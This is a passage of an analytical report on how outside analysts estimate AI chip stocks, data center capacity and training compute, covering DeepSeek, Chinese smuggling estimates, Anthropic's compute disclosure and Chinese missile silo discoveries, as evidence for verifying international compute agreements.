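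Analysts could also confuse one project with another, because so many are being built around Ulanqab. In October, 22 computing projects were under construction in one industrial zone there. VNET had signed up in August for another 2 GW in the city, as Kuai Keji's *北方小城化身中国最热AI工地！近3万建设工人 Deepseek梁文锋在此砸下400亿* (2026) reports. A notification giving only "VNET, Ulanqab" could soon refer to more than one campus.

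### If China had notified the site

If China had told the United States in August that Huawei was running 113,000 Ascend chips at Horinger, equal to 81,000 H100e, Epoch AI's study would have confirmed that a large, recently finished data center stood there and was probably working. It would also have supported the declared order of magnitude. The study would have been strong evidence against a declaration of 10,000 H100e or a million.

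The study could not have confirmed a declared number of chips. Declarations of 50,000 and 120,000 H100e would both have fallen within its interval, leaving the United States no good reason to prefer one to the other. An agreement requiring notification above 100,000 H100e would have had the same problem, because the study can't show whether the site is above or below that threshold.

The comparison with Colossus 2 is much less sensitive to the uncertainty in Horinger's capacity. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 has about 14 times the capacity of Horinger, and the ratio would still be about eight if Horinger's capacity were at the top of its interval.

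China could also have challenged the study in detail. Epoch AI publishes its calculations, along with satellite views that label the buildings, cooling equipment and backup power. A Huawei engineer who knew that Epoch AI had misidentified a cooling unit could point out the mistake. But to settle the number of chips, Huawei would have to release information that the images can't provide, such as an inventory of its racks.

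## Chip counts from supply chains: DeepSeek and the Xinjiang data centers

Satellites can't photograph the chips inside a building, so for Horinger, Cottier and Bye had to rely on estimates of Huawei's sales. Analysts make such estimates by following the supply chain. They study a chipmaker's revenue, the number of parts it could get, cross-border shipments and buyers' tenders, and they interview people in the trade. The result is usually a total for a company or a country, and it often doesn't show where the chips are or whether they have been switched on.

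### From revenue to chips

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* is an open database of the AI chips that the largest makers have sold. For Nvidia, the estimate is a division:

Chips sold = revenue from one type of chip / average price per chip

Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing hardware every quarter but doesn't consistently break it down by type of chip. Epoch AI estimates the breakdown from executives' comments to investors and takes prices from news reports and analysts. It estimates that Hopper, the generation of Nvidia chips that includes the H100, brought in about $126 billion through October 2025. That is 4.2 million chips at an average price of $30,000, or 5 million at $25,000.

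The price is even less certain for Google's chips. Google buys them from Broadcom, which oversees their manufacture, so Epoch AI estimates the price from production costs and Broadcom's profit margin. It estimates about $12,000 for the v7 chip, while one research firm estimated $8,000. At the lower price, the same money would buy 50 percent more chips.

In most of Epoch AI's 90 percent intervals, the upper bound is about twice the lower bound. Companies have disclosed totals for three groups of chips, so Epoch's estimates can be compared with them.

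| Chips | Epoch AI's estimate (millions) | Company's figure (millions) | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia Hopper, through October 2025 | 4.3 | 4 | 8% too high |
| Nvidia Blackwell, through October 2025 | 2.54 | 3 | 15% too low |
| Amazon Trainium2, through 2025 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 79% too high |

Epoch AI's estimates for Nvidia closely match the company's figures, but Epoch AI knew those figures when it chose its price assumptions. According to the database's changelog, a bug fix once pushed its Hopper count above Nvidia's figure. Epoch AI then raised its price assumptions, which brought the count back almost to where it had been. This is a sensible way to improve an estimate, but it means the close match no longer tests the method.

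Epoch AI's Trainium2 estimate was tested when Amazon disclosed on February 5, 2026, that more than 1.4 million chips had "landed". Epoch AI had published its estimate in early January, and an interval of its usual width would have missed Amazon's figure. Epoch AI estimated, partly from satellite images, that Amazon had about 1 million of the chips at two large sites. Its first total of about 2.5 million therefore implied another 1.5 million elsewhere, when the true number was probably closer to 400,000. The mistake was probably in the count for other sites rather than in the satellite work.

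Huawei does not publish a count, so Epoch AI combines other analysts' estimates, arriving at 800,000 Ascend chips for 2025. SemiAnalysis had projected 805,000 and the research firm Bernstein 700,000. The US Commerce Department's figure was only 200,000, but Epoch AI suspects that it covers only chips made entirely in China. For the 910C, Huawei's main chip that year, Epoch AI mostly followed SemiAnalysis because its work was more detailed, so Epoch AI's total does not independently confirm SemiAnalysis's.

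The interval for Huawei is also too narrow. Epoch AI gives 450,000 to 620,000 H100e for 2025, but the mix of chips estimated by Bernstein, a well-known research firm, would come to about 390,000 H100e.

Company disclosures can correct such figures, as in the case of Cambricon, a smaller Chinese chip designer. Cambricon reported selling 117,436 units of all kinds in 2025, and Epoch AI subtracts about 7,000 small, cheap chips to get 110,000 AI chips. Months later, *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) still estimated 142,000, more than Cambricon had produced.

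### Memory, customs records and tenders

Analysts can also estimate chip production from the supply of a scarce part. Leading AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor, and US export controls limit Huawei's supply. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 two Chinese companies can supply enough of this memory for 240,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips in the 96-gigabyte version, or 160,000 in the 144-gigabyte version.

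Epoch AI's total for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascend chips, the same number Huawei reportedly expects to ship. But half of that total is a different model, the 950PR, which probably doesn't use high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI took the 950PR figure from a press report of Huawei's plans, so the match is only partly independent. Another third of the total is chips that need stockpiled or smuggled memory, and the amounts of that memory are hard to verify.

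Epoch AI also estimates how much silicon and packaging capacity AI chips use, but it calculates those estimates from its chip counts, so they can't be used to check the counts.

Customs records are useful because two governments record the same trade. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that in 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. It describes the gap as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. This caution is warranted because two customs services may classify the same goods differently, and not every server contains AI chips.

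Tender records are more specific but cover much less. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, studied Chinese procurement, trade and company records and found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips in about six months, for $1.7 million. It also identified 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million, which would be roughly 440 chips at the same price. C4ADS warns that its findings almost certainly understate the trade.

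### DeepSeek: 2,048 chips and 50,000 chips

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, became famous in January 2025 because its models seemed remarkably cheap to train. The company stated in its technical report on the V3 model that it had used 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. It reported 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days on all 2,048 chips. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the cost was $5.6 million.

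On January 31, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated in SemiAnalysis's *DeepSeek Debates* that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Hopper chips and that its servers cost about $1.6 billion. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek might not be as disruptive as claimed* compared that chip count with the 2,048 that DeepSeek had reported and treated the larger number as undermining the company's story.

The two numbers are compatible because DeepSeek reported how many chips it used for one training run, while SemiAnalysis estimated how many the company could use in total. Patel and colleagues point out that all AI laboratories have many more chips than they commit to a single run. They say DeepSeek and High-Flyer shared the chips and also used them for research, trading and answering users' queries. DeepSeek's report excluded the cost of earlier research and experiments from the $5.6 million. Many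 commentators, though not DeepSeek, misleadingly treated that sum as the whole cost of developing V3.

Some people also turned 50,000 Hopper chips into 50,000 H100s, a mistake that Patel and colleagues correct. They counted about 10,000 H100s and 10,000 H800s, which are equally fast at arithmetic. The rest were presumably H20s, a much weaker chip for the Chinese market, and some of those were still on order. An H20 has about 15 percent of an H100's peak performance, so the whole stock would be equivalent to about 24,500 H100s:

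10,000 + 10,000 + (30,000 × 0.15) = 24,500 H100e

Patel and colleagues do not explain where the 50,000 figure came from, and they refer readers to a paid model for details. They write that they are "confident" DeepSeek had spent more than $500 million on chips, a minimum that is less than a third of their $1.6 billion estimate for servers. Readers could not reproduce either figure from the article.

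The 10,000 H100s are the most sensitive part of the estimate. Nvidia could legally sell H800s to China until October 2023 and H20s until April 2025, but the United States had barred H100 sales there since 2022. Gregory Allen, a technology policy analyst, told a House of Representatives committee that DeepSeek would have reason to hide any H100s it used. An analyst can therefore infer very little from DeepSeek's silence about H100s, but a motive for secrecy is not evidence that the chips exist.

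### What came out about DeepSeek later

In September 2025, DeepSeek published a paper in *Nature* on R1, the reasoning model it had built on V3. The company reported using 512 H800s for about 147,000 chip-hours, about 5 percent of the total for V3, at a cost of $294,000. It also said it had used older A100 chips for preparatory experiments, which fits SemiAnalysis's report that High-Flyer had bought 10,000 of them in 2021.

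The *Nature* figures count against one of SemiAnalysis's arguments. Patel and colleagues had claimed that DeepSeek's original R1 paper left out the amount of computing because it would have shown that the company had more chips than it had suggested. If the later figures are accurate, R1 needed only a quarter as many chips as V3, so DeepSeek had little to hide. But the figures don't limit how many chips the company could have had in total.

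The next evidence was a leaked transcript that spread online, attributed to a July 2026 meeting in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, answered investors' questions for about four hours. Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek had paused its next fundraising round and that Liang was frustrated by the leak. This suggests that the meeting took place and that at least some of the transcript is genuine, but not that every number in it is correct.

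In the transcript, Liang reportedly told investors that DeepSeek had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series. Cunningham calculated that this many Huawei chips could plausibly handle DeepSeek's current traffic and that the four-to-one ratio is reasonable for running models. For training large models, he estimated that matching one Nvidia GB300 would take eight to ten Huawei chips. These calculations show that Liang's numbers are possible, but they concern Huawei chips in 2026, so they can't confirm or refute an estimate of Nvidia chips in January 2025.

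The estimate may be right, but nearly two years after SemiAnalysis published it, outsiders still have no verified figures to check it against, either for DeepSeek's total chip stock or for the 10,000 H100s.

DeepSeek's plans are equally hard to check. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* relays Bloomberg's report that the company is preparing to order a large number of Huawei chips for a site of about 1 GW in Ulanqab. The sources are anonymous, the size of the order is unknown, and DeepSeek has not confirmed the plan. Satellite images could eventually show whether a data center that large exists.

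### Three dozen data centers in the desert

Bloomberg's investigation of data centers in western China, published in July 2025, relied much more on documents. Its reporters studied investment approvals, tenders and company filings, looked at satellite images and visited Yiwu, a county in Xinjiang. They found that Chinese companies planned to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in 39 data centers. About 70 percent of the chips were meant for a single compound in Yiwu, according to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*. That would be about 80,000 chips, with roughly the computing capacity that Epoch AI later estimated for Huawei's whole Horinger campus.

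The reporters confirmed that builders were at work in Yiwu, but not that any of the chips had arrived. The companies' filings did not explain how they would get the chips. Eight operators in Yiwu ignored or refused interview requests, or agreed and then canceled. Bloomberg said it had no evidence that China had obtained 115,000 restricted chips or was able to. Other outlets were less careful. Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers* presents the plan as a completed purchase in its headline, although the article itself questions whether China could get the chips.

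Analysts could use images to test part of the plan. Since 10,000 H100s need about 10 MW, 80,000 would need about 80 MW and a lot of cooling equipment. If the finished buildings had cooling for only 10 MW, the companies could not be running 80,000 H100s there. But cooling for 80 MW would not prove that the chips were H100s, because they could be Huawei chips instead.

### How many restricted chips reached China

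Whether the plan was realistic depended on how many chips smugglers could supply. People familiar with US government investigations told Bloomberg that they had not known of the Xinjiang projects and doubted that any smuggling network could deliver more than 100,000 chips to one place. Two senior Biden administration officials estimated that all of China had about 25,000 restricted chips, less than a quarter of the 115,000 planned for the 39 data centers.

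Private estimates are much higher. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Part of its evidence was 132 advertisements on three Chinese online marketplaces. The researchers inferred a total stock of about 100,000 H100s from the quantities some sellers gave, but they describe the data as "patchy and likely unreliable". Several sellers may have advertised the same servers, and others may have offered chips they did not have.

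Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled through 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. This covers a longer period than the CNAS estimate, and newer chips count as more than one H100e each. The lower end is better supported, because indictments and investigative reporting point to nearly 300,000 H100e of diverted or missing chips. The median also depends on Epoch AI's estimate of undetected smuggling.

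If even the lower end is roughly right, the officials' figure of 25,000 was probably much too low, and Chinese buyers as a group could have obtained 115,000 chips. That doesn't mean smugglers could have sent most of them to one county in Xinjiang.

### From plans to installed chips

Chinese policy may have changed the plans before the chips could arrive. In November 2025, Reuters reported that the Chinese government had told state-funded data centers not to use foreign AI chips. According to The Jakarta Post's *China bans foreign AI chips from state funded data centers, sources say* (2025), Reuters's sources did not know whether the rule applied nationwide, but most Chinese data centers had received some state money. eWeek's *China Blocks Foreign AI Chips in State Data Centers* mentions the suspension of a project in an unnamed northwestern province that had planned to use Nvidia chips. As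 of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published evidence that the Yiwu compound had received its 80,000 chips.

Reuters had the same difficulty with a larger set of documents. It reviewed more than 150 Chinese tenders, investment plans, contracts and company disclosures and found over $3 billion of projects designed around restricted Nvidia chips. AsiaOne's *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3.9b in Chinese AI projects* (2026) explains that the total mixes plans, signed contracts and completed installations and includes the cost of buildings and power systems. One site in Gansu province was supposed to receive thousands of chips by the end of the year, but Reuters could not establish whether they had arrived.

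According to the same article, Nvidia told investors in August 2026 that it was effectively shut out of China's data center market, but the research firm IDC estimated that Nvidia chips made up 34 percent of China's AI chip shipments in the first half of the year. Both could be true if many of the chips reached China through other companies.

Some documents show purchases or installed equipment, not just plans. AsiaOne reported that procurement records show a university with close ties to the Chinese military bought H200 chips in October 2026 (*Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*, 2026). In late November, Bloomberg reported that equipment installed at a Shanghai data center included a GB300 rack, one of Nvidia's most powerful products (The Business Times, *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang*, 2026).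 According to Stan's *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (2026), a company called Shuoyao had pledged the rack as security for a $14 million loan, and Bloomberg traced the rack to the server maker Gigabyte.

A loan pledge is better evidence than an investment plan, because a lender has good reason to check that the collateral exists. But the strongest documents cover only dozens of chips (a GB300 rack holds 72), and the claims that matter to governments involve hundreds of thousands.

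### Sources that nobody else can question

Analysts who rely on confidential sources can argue that people in the trade know things that no image or public record will show, and the smuggling investigations support them. According to Allen, journalists at The Information interviewed members of eight networks, each of which provided evidence of H100 deals worth more than $100 million. The Information later found that smugglers had copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and attached them to other machines before an inspection. A satellite could not have detected this, and even an inspector on site might have missed it.

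However, nobody else can repeat an interview with an anonymous source. If State B cited such a source against State A's notification, A could reply that the source was lying, was selling something or worked for B, and A would sometimes be right. B's own intelligence service might have given the journalist the information, in which case B would be treating its own claim as outside corroboration. Proprietary data have a similar weakness. If A disputed SemiAnalysis's conclusion about DeepSeek, nobody could show both sides how the firm reached it.

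A confidential source is much more useful when their information leads to something others can examine, such as a tender, a loan pledge or a building at a known address. A could still dispute what the evidence meant, but B would no longer have to ask anyone to trust a source it couldn't name.

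## Estimates of training compute and developers' later disclosures

A notification may concern a model instead of a building or its chips. For example, State A might tell State B that one of its companies has started a training run above an agreed size. Satellite images can't show what a data center's chips are computing. Outside analysts therefore estimate training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) from the developer's disclosures and the model's performance.

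Regulators already use training compute to decide which models need attention. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, give the threshold as 10<sup>25</sup> operations in the EU's AI Act and 10<sup>26</sup> in the AI Diffusion Framework, a US rule at the time. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using such thresholds to trigger notification requirements and closer scrutiny. Two states could easily adopt a similar threshold for their notifications to each other.

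### Two ways to count operations

Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes the two standard methods. The first works from the model's design:

Training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. These figures apply to dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, so analysts should count only those.

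The second method works from the hardware:

Training compute = chips × peak speed × utilization × time

Utilization is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice, typically 30 to 50 percent in large training runs.

DeepSeek disclosed enough about its V3 model to try both. V3 has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on about 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (15 × 10<sup>12</sup>) = 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations

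DeepSeek's 2.788 million chip-hours for V3 come to about 10<sup>10</sup> chip-seconds. With the H100's peak speed, which the H800 shares, and 40 percent utilization, the second formula gives:

10<sup>10</sup> × (1.979 × 10<sup>15</sup>) × 0.4 = 7.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations

The second answer is 2.4 times the first, even though both use DeepSeek's figures. The likely cause is the utilization figure. The calculation uses the peak speed for 8-bit arithmetic, and the first answer implies that DeepSeek achieved only about 17 percent of that peak. With the 16-bit peak, which is half as high, the second formula gives 4.0 × 10<sup>24</sup>. Epoch AI prefers the first method when it has the data, because the second usually requires an assumption about utilization.

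Most leading developers disclose much less than DeepSeek did. Epoch AI notes that some say only that training took "months". If a developer had used 50,000 H100s, two months of training at 30 percent utilization and 16-bit precision would come to 7.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Four months at 50 percent utilization would come to 2.6 × 10<sup>26</sup>, or twice that at 8-bit precision. An analyst who knew the exact number of chips still couldn't tell whether the run had passed 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

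### Anthropic's statement of December 4

The main check on such estimates came on December 4, 2026, when Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and that public estimates had typically been too high. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, made the same point on X. According to a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the 10<sup>26</sup> limit includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards.

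Anthropic gave a ceiling for most of its models rather than a figure for each, and it does not appear to have said which estimates it meant. Epoch AI's list of models above 10<sup>25</sup> operations is an obvious candidate, but Anthropic's statement does not cover the newest Claude models on the list because they date from 2025. The list's largest estimate for a Claude model, which Epoch AI labels "speculative", is 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations for Claude Opus 4.

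In Epoch AI's documentation, that label means the 90 percent interval extends by a factor of 31 in either direction. For Opus 4, the interval would run from half the EU threshold to more than 40 times the American one. Epoch AI's notes on the model suggest a much narrower range, from 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>26</sup>, but even that range doesn't settle whether Opus 4 passed 10<sup>26</sup>. Epoch AI does not appear to have replied to Anthropic by December 5.

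Vladimir Nesov, who publishes compute estimates on LessWrong, did respond, in a comment on backslashN's post. He had guessed that Anthropic initially trained its Opus 4.x models with 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. His old and new assumptions show how much depends on a parameter count that Anthropic has never published:

| | Active parameters (billions) | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (operations) |
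| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier guess | 650 | 120 | 3.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| Revised guess | 450 | 60 | 7.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> |

Nesov's revised estimate of the model's size is only about 30 percent smaller, but his compute estimate falls by a factor of four. This is partly because analysts assume a developer trains a larger model on more text. If the number of tokens per parameter stays fixed, doubling the parameters quadruples the compute. Nesov also halved the tokens per parameter. He had tried to make his numbers fit Anthropic's likely profit margins, and after the disclosure he could still do so by changing other assumptions, such as how efficiently the chips run. Since the margins fit both compute estimates, they were only a weak constraint.

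Nesov points out that "most" allows exceptions. He thinks Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. But Anthropic said that some of the models below the limit advanced the frontier, so not all of them are small and cheap.

Nobody outside Anthropic has audited the statement, and the company has an interest in making it because efficient training impresses investors and customers. Kaplan was also arguing with OpenAI about how to limit frontier development, and low compute figures support his case for measuring what finished models can do.

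Other facts make a deliberate understatement less likely. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic has been asking regulators since June to lower the threshold for large developers to 10<sup>25</sup>, which McCandlish expects would affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals. He also conceded that publishing the information had a competitive downside. B could not count on such reassurance from A, which would have an obvious reason to understate a run's size if that let it avoid a notification.

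Outside evaluators with access to a company's records could check such a claim, though the public might not see their evidence. The nonprofit METR had extensive access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes the company's plan to let several outside organizations verify its measurements, including those of how it allocates its compute.

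### Why efficient developers look bigger than they are

Analysts can also estimate compute from test scores when a developer discloses too little for either formula. For each test, Epoch AI fits a curve relating compute to scores, using models whose training compute is known. It then uses each curve to estimate the compute that would produce the other model's score, and takes the median across tests.

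To test this method, Epoch AI hid the true figure for each of several models and estimated it from the others. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 percent interval from 1.1 to 5.0. The first four rows of the table come from that test, so the disclosures existed before the estimates, while in the last two rows the estimate came first.

| Model | Outside estimate (10<sup>24</sup> operations) | Developer's disclosure (10<sup>24</sup> operations) | Estimate divided by disclosure |
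| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 405B | 26 | 38 | 0.7 |
| Qwen-2 | 3.4 | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 15 | 7.9 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 4.6 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36 | 11–100, inferred from cost | 0.4–3.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.x (Nesov) | 300 | Under 100, if Anthropic's "most" includes it | Over 3 |

The least accurate estimate was for DeepSeek-V2, from a company known for training models cheaply. The method assumes that a developer gets about as much performance from each operation as the makers of the comparison models did. If the developer gets more, the method overestimates the compute it used. This may also have happened with Claude, since McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, though he acknowledges he can't see their data.

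Epoch AI knew about this bias and declined to estimate the training compute of Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro from test scores, because newer training methods would probably make the estimate too high. It also doesn't use the method for models trained to reason at length before answering, which by 2026 include many of the models that a notification would cover.

The Claude 3.5 Sonnet estimate looks better because it falls inside the range used to check it, but almost any sensible guess would too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later wrote that the model had cost "a few $10M's" to train. Epoch AI converted a nearly identical remark about Claude 3.7 Sonnet into a range from 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and the table uses that range for 3.5 Sonnet.

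An average error of 2.2 is tolerable for studying long-term trends, but determining whether a model exceeds a threshold requires more accuracy. By 2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models above 10<sup>25</sup> operations and another 22 that it believed were below that level but could not confidently rule out.

### GPT-5 and the missing confirmation

More than a year before Anthropic's statement, Epoch AI judged it "very likely" that a leading model, GPT-5, had used less training compute than its predecessor (*Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, 2025). It argued that OpenAI had found a cheaper way to improve its models by putting more effort into post-training, the stages that follow the initial training on text.

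Epoch AI illustrated the savings with rough numbers. OpenAI might have spent $200 million on GPT-4.5's initial training and $2 million on post-training. With the new techniques, a model with $20 million of initial training and the same $2 million of post-training could have performed equally well. Epoch AI thought OpenAI lacked the time to apply these techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5.

OpenAI does not appear to have confirmed or denied the conclusion about GPT-5. But in November 2026 it published the pretraining loss of many of its models, which measures how well they predict text before post-training (lower is better). 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) compares some of these losses with scores on Anthropic's index of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and scored 137, while OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had a worse loss, 0.902, but scored 149.

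OpenAI had therefore built a stronger model from a weaker base model, as Epoch AI believed it did again with GPT-5. The earlier reasoning model o1 and GPT-4o have almost the same loss, which also supports Epoch AI's inference that o1 was built on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. This evidence does not establish how many operations OpenAI used to train GPT-5.

If Epoch AI is right that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, a threshold set between the two would have required a notification only for GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks. Kaplan expects the problem to last. According to 机器之心, he thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations in one run.

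Simple extrapolation would not have predicted this change. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Growth at that rate from its estimate of 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for GPT-4 in March 2023 would give 2.6 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP by March 2026, 26 times Anthropic's ceiling. Epoch AI had warned in its GPT-5 article that the models using the most compute were often not the best, and that most of the best had used less than three times as much as GPT-4.

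An honest figure can also mislead, depending on what the developer includes. Epoch AI's comparison of GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 covers only the final training runs, and Epoch thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute once experiments are added. Epoch also asks whether a small model's total should include the compute for a larger model that wrote some of its training data. If an agreement excluded that compute, a party could train a very large model, keep it private, and truthfully declare only the small model trained on its output.

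### Why the size of a site reveals little about a run

B can see data centers but not training runs, and it cannot reliably infer a run from the size of a site because a large site can do far more than one run. New Carlisle has the computing capacity of 818,000 H100s. At 40 percent utilization and 16-bit precision, the whole site could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about three and a half days. A developer that spread a run of that size over 90 days would need only 4 percent of the site, and B could not pick out such a small share from images of the coolers.

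At $2 per chip-hour, a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations on H100s would cost about $140 million, while Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Much of a developer's capacity serves users, and much of the rest goes to research. Epoch AI concluded from media reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or answering queries.

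Chip ownership is also a poor guide to how much computing capacity a developer uses. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), cloud companies own virtually all the capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use. Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google, and in 2026 it began renting from SpaceX, whose AI division competes with Anthropic.

Even a developer's total computing capacity is uncertain. Epoch AI's main evidence for Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025 is a leaked memo to investors in which OpenAI, a rival, guessed 1.4 GW. That would give Anthropic about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but Anthropic reportedly spent only 42 percent as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year. Epoch AI suggests several explanations for the mismatch, including Anthropic's use of cheaper chips.

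A training run can also use more than one cluster of chips. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, recalled that no single cluster had enough compute for GPT-4.5, so "we had to go to multicluster training" (quoted in *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on the model). An analyst who treated the largest cluster as the limit on a run would have set the limit too low.

B can use a site's capacity to estimate the most compute a training run there could have used. If Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's Horinger campus is right, the site would need about 36 days for 10<sup>26</sup> operations and about ten years for 10<sup>28</sup>. B could safely reject a claim that Huawei had completed the larger run there in a few months, but couldn't tell from capacity whether the smaller one had happened.

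The ceiling is also less useful for finding secret training runs than it once seemed. A 10 MW data center with 10,000 H100s, about the smallest that analysts can recognize by its cooling, could complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in just under ten months. backslashN called Anthropic's statement "really bad news" for proposed international agreements that rely on verifying compute.

Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require. He guesses that training a model as capable as Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, would still take about 10<sup>26</sup> operations with the newest methods, and that later models would take more. This is only partly reassuring, because a hidden 10 MW site could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations within a year, enough to train such a model if its operators knew those methods.

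## Nuclear and missile sites: a longer record of private analysis

Private analysts have studied nuclear and missile sites for much longer than data centers, so later evidence has had more time to support or overturn their claims. Four well-known cases had very different outcomes. In 2021, analysts found more than 200 missile silos that China had not announced. An estimate of China's warheads was probably more than ten times too high. In Syria, inspectors suspected that a cotton mill was a uranium enrichment plant. The New York Times treated a real North Korean missile base as evidence of deception.

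### China's silo fields, 2021

On June 30, 2021, The Washington Post reported that China was building 119 silos, the underground tubes that hold large missiles ready for launch, in the desert near Yumen in Gansu province. Decker Eveleth had found them in commercial satellite images, building on earlier work with Jeffrey Lewis of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in California. Lewis and Eveleth counted 120 in *Chinese ICBM Silos* (2021), about 3 km apart and spread over roughly 1,800 square kilometers. Until then, China had only about 20 silos for intercontinental missiles, according to *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered* (Bugos and Masterson, 2021).

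Large shelters covered the construction work at most of the sites, so Eveleth could not see a silo. He recognized the shelters from Jilantai, a missile training area where silo parts had been visible outside the same kind of shelter. At some Yumen sites, images showed a round excavation before the shelter went up. Trenches, presumably for cables, connected each possible control center to ten silos.

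Finding the field depended on the company Planet, whose satellites photograph the area almost daily with 3-meter pixels. A sharper satellite image covers only about 80 square kilometers, so covering the field once would have taken at least 23 of them, and nobody knew where to point the camera. Even with Planet's images, the field went unnoticed for 15 months. Most of the construction took place in the last few of those months. Lewis and Eveleth first said that all of it did, then checked older images and corrected the start date to March 2020.

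On July 26, Matt Korda and Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists announced a second field near Hami, 380 km northwest of Yumen. Yeni Şafak's *US scientists claim China building 2nd missile silo field* gives their estimate of about 110 silos. Domes covered only 14 sites at the time, and Korda and Kristensen inferred most of the rest from the grid. In August, a US Air Force institute reported a third field, in Inner Mongolia, with at least 29 silos.

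Some people in China suggested that the structures were foundations for wind turbines. Global Times' *US triggers China's urgency to strengthen nuclear deterrent* (2021) repeated the idea but added that no official source had confirmed it. The suggestion had some basis. According to Futurism's *What's the carbon footprint of mutually assured destruction?*, another imagery analyst, James Lewis, found a wind farm under construction beside the silos.

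The best evidence against the wind farm theory came when builders took the shelters down. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Closer Look at China's Missile Silo Construction* reports that they had removed more than 40 by late 2021. This exposed what looked like silo hatches on raised mounds, with small buildings beside them and access roads wide enough for long trucks to turn. At Jilantai, a satellite had photographed a hole six meters wide inside a shallower one, and later what appeared to be a crew loading a missile. The analysts also compared the fields with a real wind project that had a similar pattern. The wind project's structures were much closer together, and sharper images showed that they were smaller and looked quite different.

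### What Washington and Beijing have said about the silos

US officials soon endorsed the findings. After the Hami report, US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, wrote that the public had discovered "what we have been saying all along", as quoted in Newser's *Satellites spot new silo field for nuclear missiles in China*. In December 2025 the Pentagon estimated that China had "likely loaded" more than 100 silos in the three fields with DF-31-class missiles, according to Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable* (2025).

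The counts have held up too. The Federation of American Scientists' *Global Risk* now gives up to 320 launchers for the three fields. Subtracting the original count of about 230 for Yumen and Hami leaves about 90 for the third field, where the Air Force institute counted 29 when construction had only just started.

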